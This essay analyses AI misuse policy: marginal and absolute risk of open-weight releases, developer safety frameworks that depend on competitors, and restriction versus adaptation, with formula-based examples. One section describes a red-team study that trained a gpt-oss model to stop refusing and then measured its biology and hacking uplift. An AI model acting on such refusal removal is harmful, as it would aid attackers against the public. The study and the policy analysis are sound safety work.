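Restraint may also affect what rivals and regulators do later. Glover described spirals, in which each person's act makes others more likely to do the same, as when selling a currency lowers its price and persuades more people to sell. A risky release can start a spiral if the next developer cites it to argue that its own model adds nothing new. Restraint could also spread, because regulators may find it easier to require something that a leading company already does, and rivals can no longer say that nobody does it. But Glover warned that we usually can't tell where a spiral begins or how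 fast it will grow, so a developer could easily overestimate its influence.

The evidence that restraint spreads among AI developers is thin. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI cited dual-use risks when it let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before anyone else, then widened access and published the weights last. American companies had introduced similar vetted access earlier in the year, but their example may not have influenced Z.AI, which published the weights only two weeks after the announcement. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard for when developers should release weights, so one company could publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous. If Lambert is right that an open Mythos would have done only modest damage, even persuading every rival to hold back would have prevented little harm.

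### Measuring what one release adds

Developers of open models often narrow the question of whether holding back matters to a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, credits the concept to a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. In their method, an analyst picks a specific threat, such as fake emails that trick people into revealing passwords, then estimates how serious it is without the model and how well existing defences work. The analyst next looks for evidence of what the model adds and asks how easily defenders could deal with the added risk.

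A model that explains how to write a convincing fake email adds little if a search engine gives the same help. Tse and colleagues would use such comparisons to decide how much testing a release needs. A model more capable than any closed one would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below that level would get a much simpler check. They complain that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what people already have.

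The result of a marginal risk assessment depends on the baseline, and Zhang notes that a shared baseline is often hard to establish. The choice of baseline matters most when two developers are about to release similar models. If each includes the other's planned release in its baseline, both would find that their own model adds no risk, although the two releases together cause all the harm. To avoid this, each developer could leave unreleased models out of its baseline, or they could assess the two releases jointly.

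### OpenAI's test of its open models

OpenAI measured marginal risk before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Developers had usually tested whether an open model refuses dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with good technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

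The researchers first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, which cut its refusals to almost zero and left its general ability intact. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory instructions with deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles like those in security competitions, where players break into a system to find hidden text.

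They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which for biology means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests, against o3 | One point better on one test, worse on the others |
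| OpenAI's biology tests, against open models | Generally the best, though often by little |
| Outside biology tests by SecureBio | About level with o3, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with web access |
| Hacking puzzles at professional level | Slightly better than before retraining, but below o3 |
| Simulated company networks | No successes without hints |

Retraining helped much less with hacking than with biology. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical when searching published code for flaws, but would probably alert the defenders of a live network.

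The study concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add at most a little to the biological capabilities that open models already offered. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model. OpenAI was judging a release that it wanted to make, but the study tested a much worse case than a check of the model's refusals would have.

The study probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do, because the researchers didn't retrain the Chinese models in the same way. But their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. They also considered only test scores, although a model that is cheaper to run or easier to retrain could attract more attackers. Even if gpt-oss and o3 have the same score, they may pose different risks, because OpenAI can close the account of someone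 who misuses o3 but can't take back gpt-oss.

### Ten small increases

Wallace and colleagues warned that a low marginal risk isn't enough to justify a release, because a series of open releases could push capabilities to a dangerous level even if no single one made a clear difference. Developers should therefore also consider absolute risk, the total level of danger after a release.

Suppose that the yearly chance of a major attack is 1%, and that ten developers each release a model that adds 0.2 percentage points.

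| | Before | After 1 release | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack in a year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Chance of at least one in ten years at that rate | 10% | 11% | 18% | 26% |

If every developer considers an increase below 0.5 percentage points negligible, all ten models pass, and together they raise the risk from 1% to 3%. The baseline rises with each release, so the tenth developer compares 3.0% with 2.8% and sees a smaller proportional increase than the first developer did.

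These developers are like Glover's bandits. Each one that holds back prevents 0.2 points of risk whatever the others do, so its restraint does make a difference. But when two developers have identical models and either release would be enough to cause the harm, one developer's restraint prevents nothing by itself. Every release can pass a test of marginal risk in both situations, so a developer needs to know which situation it is in before relying on the result.

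A limit on absolute risk would catch the ten small increases. If the limit were 2%, the first five developers could release and the sixth could not. The sixth could fairly complain that its model is no more dangerous than the others. If it held back but the remaining four ignored the limit, the risk would still reach 2.8%. An absolute limit therefore works much better when a regulator or an agreement applies it to every developer. Tse and colleagues suggest a weaker measure that a developer can take alone, which is to review periodically whether the total trend in capabilities should change its release threshold.

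Open models quickly became more capable after the gpt-oss study. In 2025, none of the gpt-oss versions could complete even the easier simulated networks without hints. About a year later, Kimi K3 completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks. The tests were different, but the improvement is far too large for that to explain all of it. Several developers contributed to the improvement, and each could have compared its new model with the last one and found only a modest change.

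### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Many AI companies have policies that set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Zhang describes these as if-then commitments, in which a given result on a capability test triggers specific safeguards. The major developers have also had to decide what happens to those commitments if a competitor doesn't make the same ones.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI reasons that a careless release raises the risk for everyone, so the company's own safeguards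 can then prevent less of it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argues that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

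OpenAI's policy applies the no-difference argument to the decision of how well to protect a model, while Anthropic's applies it to the decision of whether to keep developing one.

| Policy | What can change | When | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Strength of safeguards | A competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection | Safeguards must stay stronger than the competitor's |
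| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Whether to pause development | Anthropic has no significant lead | The company itself judges its lead |

OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than the competitor prevents one kind of race to the bottom. If two companies both made that promise, the one with weaker safeguards could never use the other as a reason to weaken them further. But the least careful developer could still determine how far everyone else may lower their safeguards. The requirement not to increase overall risk "meaningfully" has the same weakness as any test of marginal risk, because several small reductions in safeguards could each pass it even if together they increased risk meaningfully.

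Anthropic's condition for pausing, a significant lead, isn't met when a joint pause would be most useful. If two developers with this condition are level, neither pauses, even if both think the danger is serious. This is Parfit's flat valley. Anthropic is probably right that stopping alone would then achieve little, but a policy based only on its lead gives its rival no reason to stop either. A promise to pause if the rival also pauses would give it one, because the rival's own restraint would then bring about the joint pause.

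Critics also object that the companies judge for themselves whether the conditions apply. A company under commercial pressure has an incentive to exaggerate how careless or how close behind its competitors are. Özcan and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot verify whether voluntary safety frameworks work, or even whether companies follow them. A clause that refers to a competitor's safeguards makes verification harder because it requires checking two companies instead of one.

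The older promise to pause was unconditional, but Anthropic dropped it as competition grew, and Zhang notes that nobody knows whether such commitments would hold under pressure. A conditional promise that a company keeps may prevent more harm than an unconditional one that it abandons when keeping it becomes difficult. A conditional promise can influence a rival only if the rival can meet the condition and others can check that it has. Outsiders can tell whether a company has released a model much more easily than whether it is training one, so an agreement between rivals to delay a release would be easier to enforce than one to pause development.

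## Is it better to restrict access or to prepare for its spread?

Chip controls, vetted access and agreements between developers mostly delay the spread of a capability. People who accept this still disagree about whether to put more effort into lengthening the delay or reducing the harm after it ends.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, distinguishes restrictions, which affect what AI capabilities people have, from adaptation, which takes the spread of a capability as given and reduces the harm that follows. For example, if terrorists could use AI to attack a power grid, police could deter or catch them, engineers could fix the flaws they would exploit, and hospitals could have backup power in case an attack succeeded. In the formula for expected harm, these measures mainly lower the chance of an attempt (t), its chance of success (s) and the damage (d),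 whereas a restriction mainly lowers the chance of obtaining the capability (c).

### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorist groups and small pariah states, much as governments already try to keep enriched uranium from them. They propose three kinds of control:

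- Compute security: sellers of advanced chips would need a licence and report every resale, inspectors would visit data centres, and a chip could shut down if someone moved it to a forbidden country.
- Information security: developers would guard model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, and governments would agree to prohibit the release of weights for models as good as expert virologists.
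- Safeguards: developers would filter requests and check who their users are, and governments would test these protections.

Their argument is strongest for biological weapons. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, so a single successful attack could kill a great many people before anyone had a vaccine. Even hostile governments share an interest in preventing that. After the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, the United States helped secure Russia's uranium and chemical weapons.

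Helen Toner replies in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that such controls can't last, because any given capability keeps getting cheaper. She imagines a bomb that needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors would only have to watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Tracking chips has the same problem, since someone could eventually run a dangerous model on eight chips in a basement.

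Hendrycks and colleagues concede that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution", but say it gives governments time to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. They don't say when any of the controls should end. A ban on open virologist models would also protect people only while every capable developer obeyed it.

### Using a delay to prepare

Toner would restrict access for a limited time. Her "adaptation buffer" is a preparation window, which she wants governments to use for large projects such as helping power and water companies improve their security, screening DNA orders and developing vaccines that work against many strains. She approves of the usual practice of keeping the newest models closed until open equivalents appear months or years later. Defenders also gain time if researchers can predict a capability before any model has it.

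In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to doing so. The trial with 153 novices suggests that she was early, since models from the middle of that year gave little measurable help. But when a defence takes years to build, starting too early usually does much less harm than starting too late.

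The main objection is that there may be too little time to prepare. Toner admits that AI-aided attacks could do huge damage if the necessary defences are hard to build, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking. She would be pessimistic if several new threats arrived within a few years. The problem is worst in biology, where a delay of months is short compared with the time needed to develop and distribute a vaccine. Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly argue that this is a reason to seek every extra month of delay.

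### Defences that don't rely on one control

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that restricting access to AI is a brittle strategy because it relies on a single chokepoint. If someone discovers a way to train capable models cheaply, the protection disappears, and the damage is greater if nobody has built other defences. Those defences help whatever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker doesn't use AI. When the internet made it possible for malicious software to spread by itself, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and distributed patches faster, and governments did not restrict access to computers.

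Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they propose many layers of protection. If three layers each fail independently one time in ten, all three fail only one time in a thousand. But these failures aren't independent. Once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, an attacker can avoid the filters, identity checks and account bans on closed models all at once. If there is a 30% chance of such a release within a year, there is at least a 30% chance that attackers can get the capability that year, however good the filters are. The brittleness objection is therefore a good one against controls on models, but not against checks on DNA orders, which still work after a release.

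Kapoor and Narayanan also object that restrictions limit liberty. They are most wary of government measures that come before clear evidence of harm, burden people who aren't responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. The American order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 did all three to some degree. It was precautionary, burdened a company and its customers, and came from a government department without a vote in Congress.

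They think lasting nonproliferation would require far more. A government would have to stop people from publishing open models, license new releases and perhaps restrict where researchers can work. Supporters of nonproliferation should say which of these they would accept, because otherwise each new capability could become a reason for another restriction. But governments don't always adopt the harshest measure. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime.

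The weak point in their proposal is that it needs many agencies, companies and local governments to cooperate, and they call the American government's record on this "underwhelming". A restriction may need only one department to act. Resilience measures can also restrict innocent people. For example, a laboratory has to prove its identity when it orders DNA, though far fewer people order DNA than use AI.

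### Giving defenders the same models

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that wide access to AI with hacking abilities would make computer networks safer. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before they release it. He also thinks AI adds little to what skilled hacking teams can do, because they can already break into any organisation they like. Defenders, in his view, are losing and so have a strong reason to adopt better tools quickly. He would therefore let everyone use closed models with the best hacking abilities, while the developer monitors for abuse.

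He also thinks American companies should publish stronger open models, even though attackers could use them in private. He considers it a greater danger that most organisations in democracies could come to rely on Chinese models, which would then be running commands on important servers.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that defenders benefit from AI only if organisations invest in defence. Saxe's point also applies mainly to skilled hackers. If AI lets many more people do what a skilled team can do, the number of attacks could rise a lot even if the best teams gain nothing.

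When Saxe wrote on 1 July, he could point out that the predicted crisis had not happened. GLM-5.3 and the October attacks came later, and they make his confidence harder to share, although they fell short of the collapse some people had feared. His case for wide release concerns only hacking, so someone could accept it and still want to restrict AI help with pathogens.

### The factual disagreements

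These policies rest on different answers to three factual questions.

| | Can controls slow the spread? | Who gains more from AI? | Who will build defences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, by tracking chips and guarding weights | Attackers, in biology and critical infrastructure | Governments, as AI becomes more prominent |
| Toner | For a limited time | Depends on how well defenders prepare | Governments, companies and individuals, if they treat it as urgent |
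| Kapoor and Narayanan | By a few months | Defenders, if they invest | Governments, if they improve on a poor record |
| Saxe | Hardly at all | Defenders, in hacking | The organisations under attack |

The strongest evidence is on how fast capabilities spread. Most estimates put open models four to eight months behind closed ones at hacking. That lag is closer to what Kapoor, Narayanan and Saxe assume than to what a lasting restriction would require. Nobody has measured the lag as carefully for biology, so we should be less confident about it there.

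Governments have a mixed record of paying to prepare for dangers. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, but they also cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. Two American research agencies have also paid to protect infrastructure from AI-aided hacking before it became common. However, a government that won't pay for defences may not pay for years of enforcement either, because restrictions also cost money and, on Sytsma's analysis, their cost rises as a capability gets cheaper.

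### Why software and biology differ

Whether attackers or defenders gain more can depend on how much both sides have already invested. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, measure the balance as

R = D / A

where D is what the defender invests and A is the least an attacker must invest to reach a given level of success. Attacking is easier when R is higher. In their models of invasions and of attacks through unknown software flaws, rising investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. A wall along half of a border does little good, because an invader can go around it, while a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful.

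A simple model shows how this can happen with software. Suppose that a program has N flaws, that attackers find each one with probability a and defenders with probability d, and that defenders fix a share f of what they find before anyone attacks. The expected number of flaws that attackers can use is

U = N × a × (1 − f × d)

Suppose there are 20 flaws (N = 20), both sides have equally good tools, and defenders fix everything they find. If the tools find 10% of the flaws, attackers can use 1.8 of them on average. That number rises to 5 when the tools find 50%, then falls to 1.8 at 90% and 0.2 at 99%. But if defenders fix no more than half of what they find, every improvement in the tools helps the attackers.

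The main difficulty for Saxe's argument is that many flaws go unpatched. Only about 7% of the flaws in Anthropic's October survey had patches, although that share should rise with time. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the software in critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years or decades, because operators can't shut it down or the company that made it has closed. Wide access to a good model probably helps protect a browser that updates every week, but it may put a water plant's control system at greater risk.

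*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why defense is usually easier in software than in biology. The paper is about publishing research, but the same considerations apply to releasing a model. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely and can reach millions of computers automatically. Scientists still have no vaccine for HIV, and a new vaccine has to reach people one by one. Knowing how to make a weapon may also be of little use in defending against it. For example, a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

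Many systems fall between software and biology. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks in every building. Criminals have also used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

Better AI for defenders may not be enough in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. But attackers have that advantage only once they have a working biological weapon. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda never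 made one, so for now the difficulty of making these weapons protects us more than our ability to respond to an attack.

Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. Published weights matter most to people who can run a model but can't afford to train one. In biology, a small team with laboratory experience but a gap in its expertise would be in this zone, while most novices would not be skilled enough.

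*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking whether attackers or defenders have the advantage may not be useful, because policy should try to help defenders either way. This holds for a government deciding whether to fund defences, but a developer deciding whether to release a model does need to estimate who has the advantage, because the release will help both sides.

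### When is a restriction justified?

Besides their three conditions for a restriction (other measures are insufficient, the possible harm is large and the restriction can be narrow), Anderljung and Hazell give a way to compare the harm prevented with the benefits lost. In slightly simplified form, it is

(misuses / uses) × (harm per misuse / value per use) × (share of misuses blocked / share of uses blocked) × (effect of a block on a misuse / effect of a block on a use)

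If the result is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it causes. The table applies the formula to building software exploits and to guidance on making a dangerous virus. All the figures are invented.

| | Exploits, one filter for everyone | Exploits, vetted access | Virus guidance, one filter for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuses per use | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harm per misuse, relative to value per use | 20 | 20 | 10 million |
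| Misuses blocked | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Uses blocked | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Effect of a block on a misuse, relative to a use | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Result | 0.2 | 1.2 | 30 |

A filter on exploits works badly because attackers and defenders make much the same requests. Anderljung and Hazell describe a similar problem with fake emails, where a message written to trick a particular person can look like ordinary marketing. Checking who the user is narrows the restriction on exploits enough to justify it in this example. Other measures also work fairly well against exploits where software is updated quickly, so the case for restriction is strongest before anyone has had time to repair the systems that a new model's users could attack.

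Guidance on making a virus meets the conditions more clearly. Few people need it for their work, a developer can check those who do, and nobody can undo an epidemic. The result is well above 1 even though the example assumes that a block has little effect on most misusers because they would probably have failed anyway. But the result depends heavily on the figure for harm, which nobody can measure, and a large enough guess would justify almost any restriction. This is one reason Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for acting before harm occurs.

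If an attacker can get the same help from an open model, blocking a misuse prevents no harm, however terrible that harm would be. Restricting what the attacker needs besides AI may then achieve more. Other people could probably rebuild the drug-discovery model that proposed thousands of toxic compounds, because its makers used public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell still favour restricting such models, because it is better if fewer people can use them, but they think checks on companies that make chemicals to order are probably even more important.

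### When restriction and preparation help each other

A restriction does the most good when defenders get the capability first and can act on what they learn. The model of software flaws above illustrates this, again with a program that has 20 flaws, old tools that find 30% of them and a new AI model that finds 80%. The table gives the expected number of flaws that attackers can use.

| Who uses the new model | Defenders fix 80% of what they find | Defenders fix 10% |
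|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Defenders only | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Attackers and defenders | 5.8 | 14.7 |
| Attackers only | 12.2 | 15.5 |

If defenders fix most of the flaws they find, early access cuts the number attackers can use by more than half. If they fix only 10%, early access hardly helps, and nearly all the benefit of the restriction comes from keeping the model away from attackers. That benefit ends when an equivalent open model appears. Paying people to write and install patches may then do more good than giving another group of bug-finders access.

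Attackers do best when they have the model and defenders don't. A restriction can create this situation if defenders still can't use a closed model after an open one has spread, or if they rely on the closed model and a government switches it off. Large organisations can find another supplier or get approval, but schools, small hospitals and volunteer programmers may not have the staff to do either. Academics may also lose the chance to study a model's weaknesses. A developer can reduce these harms by loosening a restriction as open models catch up, since by then it stops fewer attackers but still hinders defenders.

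A restriction can also make preparation seem less urgent, because officials who believe they have contained a danger have less reason to pay for vaccines or replace old equipment. But it can have the opposite effect, as when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and many companies hurried to look for flaws in their software. Defenders are more likely to use the time if they know roughly when it will end. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave organisations a rough deadline by forecasting that open models would match the newest closed ones at hacking during 2027. A hospital would be much harder to persuade to replace its old computers this year if the government had promised to keep such models from attackers indefinitely.
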